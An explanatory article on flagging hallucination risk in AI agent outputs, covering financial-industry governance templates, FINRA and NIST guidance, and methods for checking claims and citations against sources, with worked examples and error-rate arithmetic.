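# Hallucination-risk flags in AI agent outputs: detecting conflicting sources and unsupported claims, and sending them to expert review

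## What a hallucination-risk flag is

A hallucination-risk flag is a recorded signal that an AI agent's output, or one claim in it, needs checking. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks, such as researching a question or answering a customer, often with documents it fetches. A hallucination is content from an AI model that is false or lacks the support it appears to have. Language models write just as fluently when they are wrong as when they are right, so readers can seldom spot a hallucination from the writing alone. Some organisations therefore flag outputs and send them to an expert reviewer, who knows the subject and decides what happens to them.

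### A rule from a governance template

One written version of the rule comes from the FSI Agent Governance Framework (FSI-AgentGov), an open collection of controls and templates for US financial firms that run agents on Microsoft's software. It is not a regulator's text. Its *Template* for an "escalation decision matrix" pairs each kind of trouble with the person who must deal with it. The row for "Hallucination risk" has these entries:

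| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Conflicting sources, or "unsupported claim" flags |
| Severity | S2 ("High"), the middle of three levels |
| Automatic action | Require review |
| Escalate to | SME reviewer |
| Time limit | 8 hours |
| Required evidence | Source list and output category |

"SME" stands for subject-matter expert. The template doesn't define the two pieces of evidence, but the source list probably records the documents and data the agent used, and the output category the type of output, such as research, policy or customer communication. The action is milder than in the rows for prohibited actions, where the system blocks the agent. The whole matrix is recommended for agents that a team shares and required for enterprise agents, which include customer-facing agents.

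According to a note under the table, every trigger must be measurable. This one can be measured only after a person or some software has noticed that two sources disagree. The quotation marks around "unsupported claim" suggest that the term refers to an existing flag, but the template includes no method for raising it.

### What FINRA and NIST ask for

The template cites the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US broker-dealers, as its "regulatory driver", but the row is not a FINRA requirement.

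FINRA's 2026 oversight report, released on 9 December 2025, was its first to discuss the risks of AI agents, according to *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), a client update from the law firm Debevoise. The chapter on generative AI, FINRA's *GenAI*, defines hallucinations as cases where a model generates information that is "inaccurate or misleading, yet is presented as factual information". It lists measures that firms "may want to consider", including accuracy testing, logs of prompts and outputs, and human review of outputs with regular checks for errors. For agents, FINRA suggests that firms consider where to put a human in the loop.

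The existing rules still bind firms. FINRA Rule 3110 requires a reasonably designed supervisory system, whatever technology a firm uses. Writing as a FINRA executive, Ruppert repeats in *Emerging Trend in GenAI* that the risk of hallucination carries over to agents. His text carries a disclaimer that it creates no new requirements. The expert reviewer, the eight hours and the two triggers are the framework's own additions.

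*Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency, covers the same problem. It is a voluntary companion to NIST's general guidance on AI risk. NIST prefers the word "confabulation", and notes the complaint that "hallucination" attributes human traits to software. The term covers erroneous or false content that a system presents with confidence. It also covers outputs that diverge from the prompt or other input, or that contradict what the system wrote earlier in the same context. NIST warns separately about invented citations, which can lead people to trust an answer they should doubt. *AI In The Crosshairs* (Young, 2026) reports that a partnership with the US Treasury has since adapted NIST's general framework for financial firms.

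FINRA's definition is based on whether the content is accurate, while part of NIST's is based on whether it matches the material in the system's context. A claim can be accurate and still not match that material.

### The retention answer

Suppose an employee of a brokerage asks an agent how long the firm must keep customers' e-mails. The agent uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), so it fetches documents for the question and answers from them. It fetches two internal policies, both invented for this example. P1, from 2022, sets a six-year period starting when the customer's account is closed. P2, from 2025, sets a seven-year period, effective March 2025, but doesn't specify when the period begins or who may shorten it.

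The agent's answer makes four claims, a claim being one statement that a reader can check by itself.

| Claim | P1 (2022) | P2 (2025) | In fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The firm keeps customer e-mails for seven years | Contradicts it | Supports it | True |
| 2. The period starts when the account closes | Supports it | Silent | False |
| 3. The head of compliance may approve early deletion | Silent | Silent | True |
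| 4. The rule took effect in March 2025 | Silent | Supports it | True |

Claim 2 is false because an amendment changed the starting point, and the agent never retrieved the amendment. Claim 3 is correct, but nothing in either policy supports it.

In the table, sources support a claim when they state or imply it, and contradict it when they state the opposite. A claim is unsupported when the sources do not settle it either way, as with claim 3. Sources conflict when they cannot all be right about the same question, as P1 and P2 do on the current retention period.

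Whether a claim has a source, whether the source supports it and whether it is true are separate questions. Claim 2 is false, although its source supports it. If the agent had cited P2 for claim 3, the claim would have had a source that didn't support it, but it would still have been true. Under FINRA's definition, claim 2 is a hallucination, even though the agent took it faithfully from a company policy, and claim 3 is not. NIST's wider definition arguably covers both.

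### Two meanings of "unsupported claim"

A second FSI-AgentGov document, a *Spec* from January 2026 for recording an agent's confidence and routing its outputs, is also relevant to the trigger. It lists events that must lead to escalation or a block, however confident the agent appears to be. One is "Missing required sources for a regulated recommendation", which the *Spec* calls "unsupported claim" for short.

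In that sense, a claim is unsupported when the agent has not used every source that the firm requires for that kind of recommendation. Software can find such claims without analyzing the answer's text, by comparing the required sources with the ones the agent used.

Researchers who study hallucination use the word in a second sense, to mean a claim that its sources do not support. Microsoft's *AI 103* material also uses it this way, describing unsupported content in a response as claims that the source material does not substantiate. A person or program has to compare each claim with the text of the sources to find such content.

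The two meanings give different results for the retention answer. If the firm requires every answer about retention to draw on the 2025 policy, the first kind of flag stays off, because the agent used that policy (P2). A check of the second kind would still flag claim 3. The trigger in the *Spec* might not even apply here, since it covers regulated recommendations and the employee only asked for information. Conversely, an agent could base a sound recommendation on a published regulation that fully supports it, and still raise the first flag because it didn't use the internal policy that the firm requires.

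The second meaning appears later in the *Spec*, where the checklist for human reviewers first asks whether sources support the output. Reviewers use this checklist only on outputs already selected for review. If a firm flags only missing sources, it leaves the harder check of whether sources support the output to reviewers who may never receive the outputs that need it.

How to treat conflicting sources is also unclear, because two documents in the same framework handle them differently. The *Template* requires expert review whenever sources conflict. In the *Spec*, a conflict is one of several signals, including the number of sources and their authority, that determine whether confidence is rated high, medium or low. Whether a conflict leads to review then depends on how a firm weighs the signals and on its routing rules. A firm that adopts both documents has to decide for itself how to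 handle conflicts.

### Where the flags come from

FSI-AgentGov contains detailed instructions for Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. Copilot Studio supplies neither half of the trigger. *Control 3.10*, the framework's page on hallucination reports, stated in January 2026 that "No automated hallucination detection exists in Microsoft Copilot Studio." The accompanying set-up guide, *Portal Walkthrough*, repeated the point in April 2026.

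The two pages instead offer an intake system for complaints. A user presses the thumbs-down button or reports an inaccurate response, and the report goes to a reviewer under one of eight categories. These include factual error, fabrication, outdated information, and misleading framing (for statements that are technically true). The categories are sensible, but the system depends on users noticing that something is wrong. An employee who asks how long to keep e-mails doesn't know the answer, so nothing about claim 2 would prompt them to report it.

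Microsoft's documentation largely supports the framework. Copilot Studio has a feature called generative answers, which composes replies from sources that the customer selects. In its FAQ for that feature, as of December 2025, Microsoft writes that "The system doesn't perform an accuracy check", though the warning that follows is about errors in the chosen source, not errors that the model adds. Still, the filters that the FAQ describes target irrelevant, offensive and harmful content, and none of them compares an answer with its sources. When the "Allow ungrounded responses" setting is on, the agent can answer from the model's general knowledge, and Microsoft advises people to evaluate such answers critically and consider consulting other sources.

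*Control 2.5*, a page of the framework, lists "groundedness", meaning that a response rests on the sources provided, among the evaluation metrics built into Copilot Studio. These metrics are used for testing. As Microsoft described the process in June 2026, the maker of an agent prepares a set of questions, Copilot Studio sends them to the agent, and each response receives a score against an expected answer or a standard of quality. Microsoft's scoring methods range from exact match to general response quality. A good score is some reason to trust an agent before release, but evaluation does not flag the answers that employees receive in everyday use.

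So the rule needs a detector from elsewhere. Microsoft sells one in a separate service, Azure AI Content Safety. Its groundedness detection checks responses while the agent is in use, but only if the agent's code calls it. According to Microsoft, it marks the specific segments that lack grounding, because most faulty outputs are partly sound. Developers can also turn on a correction step, in which a model rewrites an ungrounded sentence to fit the source document if the sentence has some basis there. If it has none, the step may remove the sentence.

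If P1 and P2 are the source documents, that step could well delete claim 3, which is true, and keep claim 2, which is false but matches P1. The answer would then fit its sources better but contain one fewer true statement.

### Precision, recall and base rate

Three figures describe how well a flag works. Precision is the share of flags that point to a real problem. Recall is the share of real problems that receive a flag. The base rate is the share of all outputs that contain an error before any checking.

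All three depend on what counts as a problem, and on whether one counts claims or whole outputs. Suppose a checker flags claim 1 of the retention answer, because the sources conflict, and claim 3, because neither source supports it. If a problem means a factual error, both flags are on true claims and the checker misses the one false claim, so precision is 0 out of 2 and recall is 0 out of 1. If a problem means a conflict or a lack of support, both flags are correct and precision is 100%. If one counts outputs, the answer counts as a success even when a problem means a factual error, because it contains an error and carries a flag. A recall figure means little without the definition of a problem and the unit being counted.

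The base rate matters because flags also fall on sound outputs. Write *b* for the base rate, *r* for recall and *f* for the false-alarm rate, the share of error-free outputs that receive a flag anyway. Counting whole outputs, with a factual error as the problem:

precision = (*b* × *r*) / (*b* × *r* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

The share of flags that are correct depends on the base rate of errors, even when the checker stays the same. For example, a hypothetical checker with 80% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate might check 1,000 outputs. At a base rate of 20%, it flags 160 of the 200 faulty outputs and 80 sound ones, so two in three flags are correct. At a base rate of 5%, it flags 40 of the 50 faulty outputs and 95 sound ones. Fewer than one in three flags is then correct, and the reviewer spends most of the day on sound outputs.

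A firm therefore needs to know its own base rate. *Control 3.10* advises firms to measure a baseline for each use of an agent, because published accuracy figures vary so much with model, subject and method. User complaints are a poor substitute. The "hallucination rate" in *Portal Walkthrough* divides reports by conversations, which leaves out every error that no user recognised. Recall is also hard to measure, because the missed errors are among the outputs that nobody flagged. The *Spec* provides for regular samples of outputs at every confidence level, including high-confidence outputs that turn out to be wrong. Without some such sample, a firm can calculate its precision from the reviewers' decisions but cannot calculate its recall.

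## Checking each claim against the sources

Most recent checkers use five steps to look for unsupported claims, such as claim 3 of the retention answer. They split the answer into claims, rewrite each claim so that it makes sense on its own, find relevant passages in the sources, decide whether those passages support the claim, and combine the verdicts into one result for the whole answer.

Checking each claim against the sources goes back to FActScore, a 2023 method for grading language models. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026) describes how FActScore breaks a text into small facts, uses a language model to check each one against an outside source such as Wikipedia, and reports the share that the source supports. A score such as 90% is useful for comparing two models, but to flag outputs for review, someone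 also has to decide how bad a result must be before a reviewer sees the output.

### Splitting the answer into claims

A single verdict on a sentence can hide differences between the claims in it. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a one-sentence answer about a free trial that contains five claims. The company's documents contradict two of them, that the policy applies to all users and that verification is not required. They support two others, that the trial lasts 14 days and that verified new users can get one seven-day extension. They contain nothing on the fifth, that the trial includes priority e-mail support.

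In their system, a language model splits the answer into claims, one sentence at a time. It keeps negations, quantities, dates and words such as "may", because dropping them can change a claim's meaning. The model doesn't receive the sources at this stage, so they can't influence how it words the claims. When the researchers had it split whole answers at once, the system caught 83.0% of the faulty answers to questions instead of 89.2%, with slightly higher precision (75.5% instead of 73.5%). Splitting by sentence also links each claim to its sentence, which shows a reviewer where to look.

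If a splitter leaves claims too large, a later repair step can delete supported facts along with unsupported ones. In *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026) used a simple rule-based splitter, which treated "She was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison" as one claim. The source confirmed the possible 15-year prison term but not the arrest date. The checker gave the claim a support score of 0.00, and the strictest of their repair methods deleted all of it.

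Very small claims lose the context that gave them their meaning. The method in *The Warrant Gap* (2026) therefore has a model compare the verdict with the full claim after judging its parts. The model changes the verdict if a passage supports or contradicts the claim as a whole.

Each claim must also make sense alone. Claim 2 of the retention answer is "The period starts when the account closes". A search for those words could find a policy on trading records that might well support them, though the answer is about customer e-mails. A better version would be "The firm's retention period for customer e-mails starts when the customer's account closes". In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), a model reads a sentence with two sentences on either side, decides whether it contains anything checkable, spells out any unclear references, and only then divides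 it into claims.

Language models do these steps fairly well. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers hand-checked 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 responses. One claim misstated the response, and 13 made no sense without the surrounding text. But Oukelmoun and colleagues, who used much smaller models, call these steps the main bottleneck in their system, because a pronoun separated from the name it refers to can produce a contradiction that isn't there. A firm can test its own splitter by checking whether each extracted claim follows from the original sentence and its context. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) uses a language model for this test because an entailment classifier (described below) had shown significant limitations.

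### Finding passages and scoring support

The errors a checker can find depend on the documents it searches. Many checkers use only the passages the agent retrieved, so they miss errors that only other documents would reveal. A checker that had the same two policies but not the missing amendment would find nothing wrong with claim 2.

Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid avoided this dependence in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026). A language model answered 160 cardiology questions from memory, and a cheaper model checked each claim against a separate collection of 627 records, which the researchers had compared by hand with European treatment guidelines. A brokerage with a complete, current library of its policies could check its agent the same way and would have some chance of catching claim 2.

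Long documents have to be split into passages. Yu and colleagues use overlapping blocks of 25 sentences and check every block. Oukelmoun and colleagues divide the source into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 parts, giving at most 31 passages, so that the evidence may fit in one passage whether it is a single sentence or spread over several pages. Masimov and colleagues retrieve the five records most similar to the claim. When they limited the search to the right guideline and section, the checker caught 47 of 59 known errors instead of 42, and the share of its flags that were correct rose from 46.8% to 50.6%.

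The basic rule for turning scores into a flag has two parts:

- A claim's score is its highest support score over all the passages.
- The output receives a flag if any claim's score is below a threshold.

Using the highest score makes sense because most passages in a policy are unrelated to a given claim, and one passage that states the claim is enough to support it. The second part reflects the view that one unsupported claim can spoil an answer, however good the rest is.

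Here is the rule applied to the retention answer, with invented scores between 0 and 1, each policy treated as one passage, and a threshold of 0.5:

| Claim | Support from P1 | Support from P2 | Claim's score | Below 0.5? | In fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Seven years | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.97 | No | True |
| 2. Starts when the account closes | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.95 | No | False |
| 3. Head of compliance may approve early deletion | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.08 | Yes | True |
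| 4. In effect from March 2025 | 0.03 | 0.96 | 0.96 | No | True |

The only flag is on claim 3, which is true. A reviewer who checks only the flagged claim will confirm it and release the answer with the false claim still in it.

The rule also hides the conflict over claim 1, because P2's high score makes P1's contradiction irrelevant. Several methods therefore score contradiction separately. HallDetect, built by Oukelmoun and colleagues, subtracts the highest probability of contradiction from the highest probability of support, even if the two come from different passages. If the probability that P1 contradicts claim 1 is 0.98, the claim scores 0.97 − 0.98 = −0.01. HallDetect flags the whole response if any claim scores zero or below. A claim that no passage supports or contradicts, like claim 3, scores near zero.

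*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) includes two other ways to combine the scores. In the conservative version, one contradicting sentence is enough for the claim to count as contradicted. The other version averages the scores of all sentences that aren't neutral, which would give claim 1 a score somewhere in the middle.

Taking the best single passage also fails when the evidence is scattered. In the free-trial example, the claim about the extension depends on three sentences that never appear together in one passage, so the claim seems unsupported when checked against any one passage. Yu and colleagues add a step in which a language model rereads the full text and can overturn the first verdict. On one of their two test sets, this raised recall from 65.5% to 71.8% with almost no loss of precision. On the other, recall also rose, but precision fell enough to cancel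 the gain.

The threshold for flagging a claim involves a trade-off between missing unsupported claims and sending reviewers claims that are supported. Mulakkayala and colleagues tested a judge model (a language model that checks another model's output) on 6,921 claims from RAGTruth, a benchmark of answers in which people have marked the unsupported text. Of these claims, 1,206 contained some marked text.

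| Threshold | Claims flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,050 | 46.4% | 78.9% |
| 0.50 | 2,584 | 40.1% | 85.8% |
| 0.90 | 3,315 | 33.1% | 91.0% |

Going from the lowest threshold to the highest adds 1,265 flags, of which only 146 are correct. The score compares how likely the model is to answer "Yes" or "No" when asked whether a claim is supported, so a score of 0.5 doesn't mean that half of such claims are sound. A firm that wants a particular false-alarm rate has to measure it on its own outputs. *E-valuator* (2025) examines the same problem for whole agent runs. Treating the raw score as a probability kept false alarms below the chosen level on only some datasets, while a procedure fitted to past runs did so on all of them.

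### Entailment classifiers, word markers and judge models

An entailment classifier is a fairly small model that takes a passage and a claim and estimates the probability that the passage implies the claim, contradicts it, or does neither. The one in HallDetect needs less than a gigabyte of graphics memory, so a firm can run it on an ordinary computer without sending documents elsewhere. In 2022, SummaC used such classifiers to compare summaries with their sources sentence by sentence. In 2024, MiniCheck introduced compact models trained specifically to check statements against a document. Oukelmoun and colleagues consider MiniCheck the system most similar to their own, but they have not yet compared the two.

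In their tests, the classifier caught more unfaithful summaries when it checked smaller pieces of text. Given a whole news article and a whole summary, it caught 51.7% of the unfaithful summaries, with a precision of 83.3%. When it checked each claim separately against passages of several sizes, it caught at least 96%, but its precision fell to between 58% and 64%. The researchers split the summary and the article at the same time, so it isn't clear how much each change contributed to the gain.

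Classifier scores for supported and unsupported sentences overlap. In *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (2026), the average entailment score between a sentence and its best source passage was 0.578 for supported sentences and 0.264 for unsupported ones. With a threshold of 0.5, many supported sentences would probably fail.

Other models, such as LettuceDetect, skip the splitting and mark unsupported words directly. LettuceDetect was trained on the hand-marked text in RAGTruth. Highlighted words are easy for a reviewer to take in, but Yu and colleagues point out that LettuceDetect doesn't return the passage that would confirm or refute them, so the reviewer has to search for it. In their tests, it marked only 29.4% of the hallucinated text. Results can also vary between training runs. Mulakkayala and colleagues trained detectors of two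 sizes five times each, and one of the five runs at each size produced no usable output.

Judge models need no special training. A developer writes instructions, supplies the sources and the claim, and asks for a verdict and, if needed, reasons. But the results depend heavily on the model and the instructions. Mulakkayala and colleagues had three judge models assess the same 916 answers after a repair step. One flagged hallucinations in 65.2% of them and another in 97.7%.

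A test in *JuryProbe* (2026) shows the effect of the instructions. A panel of judge models, each given a trusted reference text, accepted all 300 sound claims but also 42 of 300 that the researchers had corrupted. The corruptions were additions that the reference didn't mention, and the judges were checking for consistency with the reference. Claim 3 of the retention answer would pass such a check because the two policies don't address the matter and so don't contradict it. It would fail a check of whether the policies state or imply it.

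A single judge model with fixed instructions can give different results from one run to the next. Masimov and colleagues ran their whole system three times, with a fresh set of answers each time. A single run caught between 35.6% and 41.2% of the 59 known errors, and the three runs together caught between 71% and 80%. Real recall is lower if there were errors that no run flagged, since the 59 don't include them.

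### Built-in grounding checks

Amazon Bedrock, a service for building AI applications, offers a check similar to Microsoft's groundedness detection, called contextual grounding. According to AWS's *AGENTSEC01-BP03 Monitor for hallucination propagation*, it scores each output against a reference text and rejects or flags anything below a threshold. AWS recommends high thresholds for safety-critical uses and lower ones for creative work. Where the reasoning is complex, it recommends adding a judge model as a second layer. The guidance includes no error rates, so a firm can't tell from it what a given threshold will catch.

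AWS also advises running the check before an agent stores anything in its memory. Otherwise, another agent can use a made-up claim as a source, and every later answer based on that claim would pass a grounding check because it would match the stored text.

Unique AI, which sells an AI assistant to businesses, runs its check automatically after each answer. According to its *How Referencing & Hallucination Checks Work*, the system saves the text of the passages the agent used, compares the finished answer with them, and shows the result as an indicator on the message. The company says the check doesn't judge whether a source is correct or up to date, which is why the indicator would be reassuring for claim 2.

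### Verdict labels

After comparing a claim with its sources, a checker labels the result, and each system uses a slightly different set of labels. *GANDR* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates claims with partial support from those with none, and adds a label for citing the wrong rule. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026) has one category for claims with no source attached and another for claims whose source nobody can assess. The table shows how several schemes would label claim 3 if the agent had cited P2 for it.

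| Scheme | Labels | Claim 3, citing P2 |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore | Supported, not supported, irrelevant | Not supported |
| AttrScore | Attributable, extrapolatory, contradictory | Extrapolatory |
| Yu and colleagues | Entailed, contradicted, baseless | Baseless |
| Masimov and colleagues | Supported, refuted, unverifiable | Unverifiable |
| Qian and colleagues | Supported, partial, unsupported, miscited | Unsupported |
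| *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* | Full, partial or no support; unassessable; no source attached | No support |

"Baseless" and "unverifiable" describe the same situation here, but the two systems handle it differently. Yu and colleagues flag an answer for one baseless claim, while the system of Masimov and colleagues acts only on refuted claims and lets unverifiable ones through. An organisation that requires review of unsupported claims would have to change that setting in the second system.

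Labels also affect any score a firm reports. Suppose the agent cites the right policy for claims 1, 2 and 4 and nothing for claim 3. Three of its four claims have full support, so it scores 75%. If the firm counts only the claims that have a source it can assess, the score is 100%. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* makes the first score the main one, so that a system can't improve its score by leaving out citations.

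Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig (2026), in *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations*, think that even the label "supported" is too broad. They asked four commercial systems for a fictional company's quarterly revenue, using a report that gave total revenue as $847.2 million. One system repeated the figure, another quoted a little more of the sentence, and a third rounded it to "over $847 million". The fourth wrote "revenue" where the report had "total revenue", assuming that the user meant the same thing. All four answers had support, but of different kinds. The differences grow with a question such as whether the company is doing well, because the system must decide what counts as doing well and the report doesn't define that. The researchers want labels for how a source supports a claim, such as direct quotation, paraphrase, deduction, or deduction that needs an extra assumption.

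This would be useful to an expert reviewer, since a quotation takes seconds to check and an inference may take an hour. But it is still only a proposal, and its authors acknowledge that a detailed scheme may be too hard to apply consistently. *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (2025) adds detail in a different way, by scoring claims from −1 (fully refuted) to 1 (fully supported) in steps of 0.1. Two people seem unlikely to agree reliably on whether a claim deserves 0.6 or 0.7.

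### How false flags add up

The checker flags an output if it flags any of the claims in it, so longer outputs are more likely to be flagged by mistake. Suppose the checker wrongly flags 3% of sound claims, and that these mistakes are independent. The probability that it wrongly flags an output with 20 sound claims is then 1 − 0.97^20, or about 46%. For an output with four sound claims, it is about 11%. To keep the probability at 10% for 20-claim outputs, the checker could wrongly flag only about 0.5% of sound claims.

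In practice, false flags tend to cluster, for instance when the splitter garbles a paragraph. The same number of mistakes then falls on fewer outputs, so the true figure is lower than 46%. But 3% may be too low. At a threshold of 0.5, the judge model that Mulakkayala and colleagues tested flagged 1,549 of the 5,715 claims that human annotators had left unmarked (27%). The repair system that relied on this judge edited 83.5% of the answers that the annotators considered clean. Another detector had already flagged all of those answers, so they were probably harder than average.

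Some of these "false" flags may have been right. Yu and colleagues report that when other researchers rechecked 408 RAGTruth answers, the number of marked hallucinations rose from 86 to 865. Scoring against the original labels penalizes a checker for finding errors the first annotators missed. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), people reviewed 25 flags that an automatic score had counted as false. In 22 cases the judge model had found a real error of a different kind, two were scoring mistakes, and one was unclear.

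Incomplete annotation is only part of the explanation. Masimov and colleagues manually reviewed all 606 flags from their first round of checking, and a doctor confirmed the ones they counted as hallucinations. Only 284 of the flagged claims contradicted the guidelines. The checker had wrongly flagged 235 others. Another 50 claims were correct according to some other source, and 37 followed a different edition of the guideline. A reviewer who received these flags would have spent more than half the time on claims that didn't contradict the guidelines in the collection.

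This makes some published targets look optimistic. Shoeibi, DeGange and colleagues suggest in *Managing hallucination risk in LLM deployments at the EY organization* that an audit practice might accept fewer than one unsupported claim per 1,000 outputs. If those outputs had 20 claims each, a checker that wrongly flagged 3% of sound claims would raise about 600 false flags. People would have to review the flags before the firm could tell whether it had met the target.

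Repeated checks can help sort the flags. Masimov and colleagues tried four ways of retrieving evidence, and 56.4% of claims flagged under all four were real errors, compared with 26.0% of those flagged under only one. A second judge model helped find errors in claims the first had accepted. The doctor found errors in 3 of the 11 claims that the second judge disputed and in 2 of the 89 that it didn't. These numbers are small, but disagreement between two checkers seems a sensible reason to send a claim to a person.

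### How well GANDR's flags matched human judgement

GANDR, which Qian and colleagues built for legal questions, is one of the few systems whose flags have been carefully compared with expert judgement. One model drafts an answer with a citation for every claim. A second copy of the model then checks each claim against the passage cited for it. This copy is given the question, the retrieved passages and the draft, but none of the drafter's reasoning.

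To test the checker, two annotators with legal training labelled 148 claims, 37 from each of the checker's four labels, without seeing its verdicts. They chose the same label for 131 claims (88.5%), with a kappa of 0.846, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The researchers used the agreed labels for those 131 claims as the standard for judging the checker.

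They then counted partial, unsupported and miscited claims together as claims that need attention. Precision was 0.802 and recall 0.875, so about four in five flags were justified and the checker caught seven in eight of the claims that needed attention.

The exact labels were much less reliable. The checker and the annotators chose the same label for only 45.8% of claims (kappa 0.275). "Miscited" was the least reliable label, with the annotators agreeing on 15 of the 35 claims that had it. The categories overlap, since the wrong passage to cite will usually also fail to support the claim. Still, the annotators could apply the labels consistently and the checker couldn't, which is a practical objection to the finer labels Sarkar and colleagues want. Qian and colleagues regard the flag as reliable and the label as advisory.

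The recall figure is an upper bound, because the annotators worked from the checker's own list of claims. Any error in a sentence the splitter dropped would go unlabelled and wouldn't count as missed. The annotators were also collaborators on the project, and they judged only the checker's labels, not its reasons for them.

The way the researchers drew the sample probably inflates recall as well. For 131 claims, the published rates work out to 96 flags, 77 of them justified, and 35 claims labelled "supported", 11 of which should have been flagged. Nearly a third of the "supported" verdicts were therefore wrong. That label would presumably be far more common in everyday use than in a sample with equal numbers of each label. If 80 of every 100 claims received it, and the error rate for each label stayed the same, the checker would miss about 25 faulty claims and catch about 16, a recall of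 about 39%. The 80% is only an assumption, but the calculation shows why a firm shouldn't expect a recall of 0.875 on its own outputs.

Claims about what a document leaves out are also hard to check, and the researchers mention them as a known edge case. One of GANDR's answers included the claim that an agreement does not address ownership of intellectual property. The checker marked it unsupported because the cited clause was about revenue sharing, but no single clause could have supported it. A person would have to read the whole agreement to verify the claim, whereas the checker relies on the best passage alone.

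### Text that the check skips and claims with no source

A missing flag can mean that a claim wasn't checked, sometimes because the checker never received the text. Unique AI checks the chat message but not the files its agent generates, such as spreadsheets or charts. If an employee asked for the retention rules as a spreadsheet, the same claims would go unchecked in that file. Information from connected tools is only partly checked, because sometimes the checker receives just a shortened summary. The system of Masimov and colleagues automatically treats statements about an individual patient as unverifiable, since a general guideline can't confirm them.

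When an agent answers from the model's general knowledge, there are no documents to check its claims against. The firm could treat every such claim as unsupported and send it to review. If that is too much work, the usual alternative is to ask the model the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Shoeibi and colleagues include such tests among their methods and treat strong variation as a sign of low reliability. According to AWS, asking the model how sure it is doesn't work well, because models also state made-up claims confidently.

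SelfCheckGPT is a well-known version of repeated sampling. In the form that Yu and colleagues tested, the model writes ten alternative answers, and a language model checks whether each one supports the original. A "yes" counts as 0, a "no" as 1 and an unclear result as 0.5, and the original answer is flagged if the average is high. This method caught only 14% and 17% of the hallucinated answers in their two test sets. A cruder version, which Oukelmoun and colleagues applied to news summaries, caught more than 98% of the unfaithful ones, but over 40% of its flags were false. Because these results differ so much, a firm would have to tune the method on its own material.

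Semantic entropy is a more precise measure of the same variation. It groups the sampled answers by meaning, so that "seven years" and "84 months" count as one answer, and then measures how widely the samples are spread over the groups. If *p*ₖ is the share of samples in group *k*, the entropy is

*H* = −Σ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ

Suppose a firm asks an agent "When does the retention period start?" ten times without giving it any documents. Six answers are "when the account closes", three are "when the e-mail is sent" and one is "at the end of the year". The entropy is about 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten answers had the same meaning and about 2.3 if they all had different meanings. The firm could flag answers when the entropy is above a chosen value.

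This catches errors that come from guessing, because a model with no firm basis for an answer tends to give a different one each time, but it misses errors the model makes consistently. A model that learned an old version of a rule in training may repeat it in all ten samples, and the entropy will be 0. The same happens when the error comes from a document. Given P1, the agent would probably write all ten times that the period starts when the account closes, so claim 2 would pass this test just as it passed the comparison with the sources.

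## Checking that citations are real and say what is claimed

Citations let a reader look up an agent's evidence, but they can be wrong. The cited work may not exist, or its title, author or date may differ from the one given. The agent may also cite a real work, with the correct details, for a claim the work doesn't support.

Suppose the agent had attached a citation to claim 3 of the retention answer, that the head of compliance may approve early deletion. Each problem needs a different check:

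| Problem | Citation attached to claim 3 | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The work doesn't exist | An "Early Deletion Policy" that the firm never issued | Search for it in a catalogue or database |
| The details are wrong | P2, with the date 2023 | Compare each field with the catalogue's record |
| The work doesn't support the claim | P2, correctly described | Read the cited passage |

Software needs only the reference to search for a cited work and compare its details. But a person or program has to read the work to find out whether it supports the claim.

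### The KPMG report

In October 2025, the accounting firm KPMG published a report on how organisations use AI agents. GPTZero, which sells tools for detecting AI-generated text, later examined the report's 45 citations. According to Engadget's *Report on the benefits of AI was reportedly full of AI hallucinations*, GPTZero found that 5 pointed accurately to real sources, 28 reworded the title of a real source or added false details, and 12 were too vague to trace. GPTZero also considered about half of the report's claims fake or misattributed.

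GPTZero has a commercial interest in such findings, but the Financial Times verified the inaccuracies. The newspaper's article, republished by Swissinfo as *KPMG report contained AI hallucinations on benefits of . . . AI*, quotes the bank UBS calling KPMG's account of UBS's AI agents "factually incorrect" and Swiss Federal Railways calling the claim about its own agents "not accurate". KPMG took the report off its websites while it investigated. A month earlier, its competitor EY had retracted a study over fake footnotes and other errors.

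KPMG also claimed that the health service in Greater Manchester had AI agents forecasting which patients would return to hospital, sorting patients by urgency and handling referrals. The footnote led to a real announcement about an AI tool for lung cancer, but the announcement doesn't mention agents doing any of those things. A database search would have confirmed that the announcement exists, but only someone who read it would have noticed the problem.

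According to GPTZero, several trade publications and a Czech newspaper had cited the report's findings before KPMG withdrew it. An agent that retrieved one of those articles could cite a real source that does state the false claim.

### Looking up the work

An exact search would miss many real works, because references often shorten a title or leave out an author. Checkers therefore use fuzzy matching, which accepts a record that is similar enough. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, searched three large bibliographic databases (CrossRef, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar) and scored each match from 0 to 100:

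score = 100 × (0.6*T* + 0.2*A* + 0.2*Y*)

*T* is the similarity of the titles, *A* is the overlap between the author lists, and *Y* is the agreement on the year, each between 0 and 1. Title similarity is the number of words the two titles share, divided by the number of distinct words across both. A score of 80 or more counts as confirmed, and 65 to 79 as probable.

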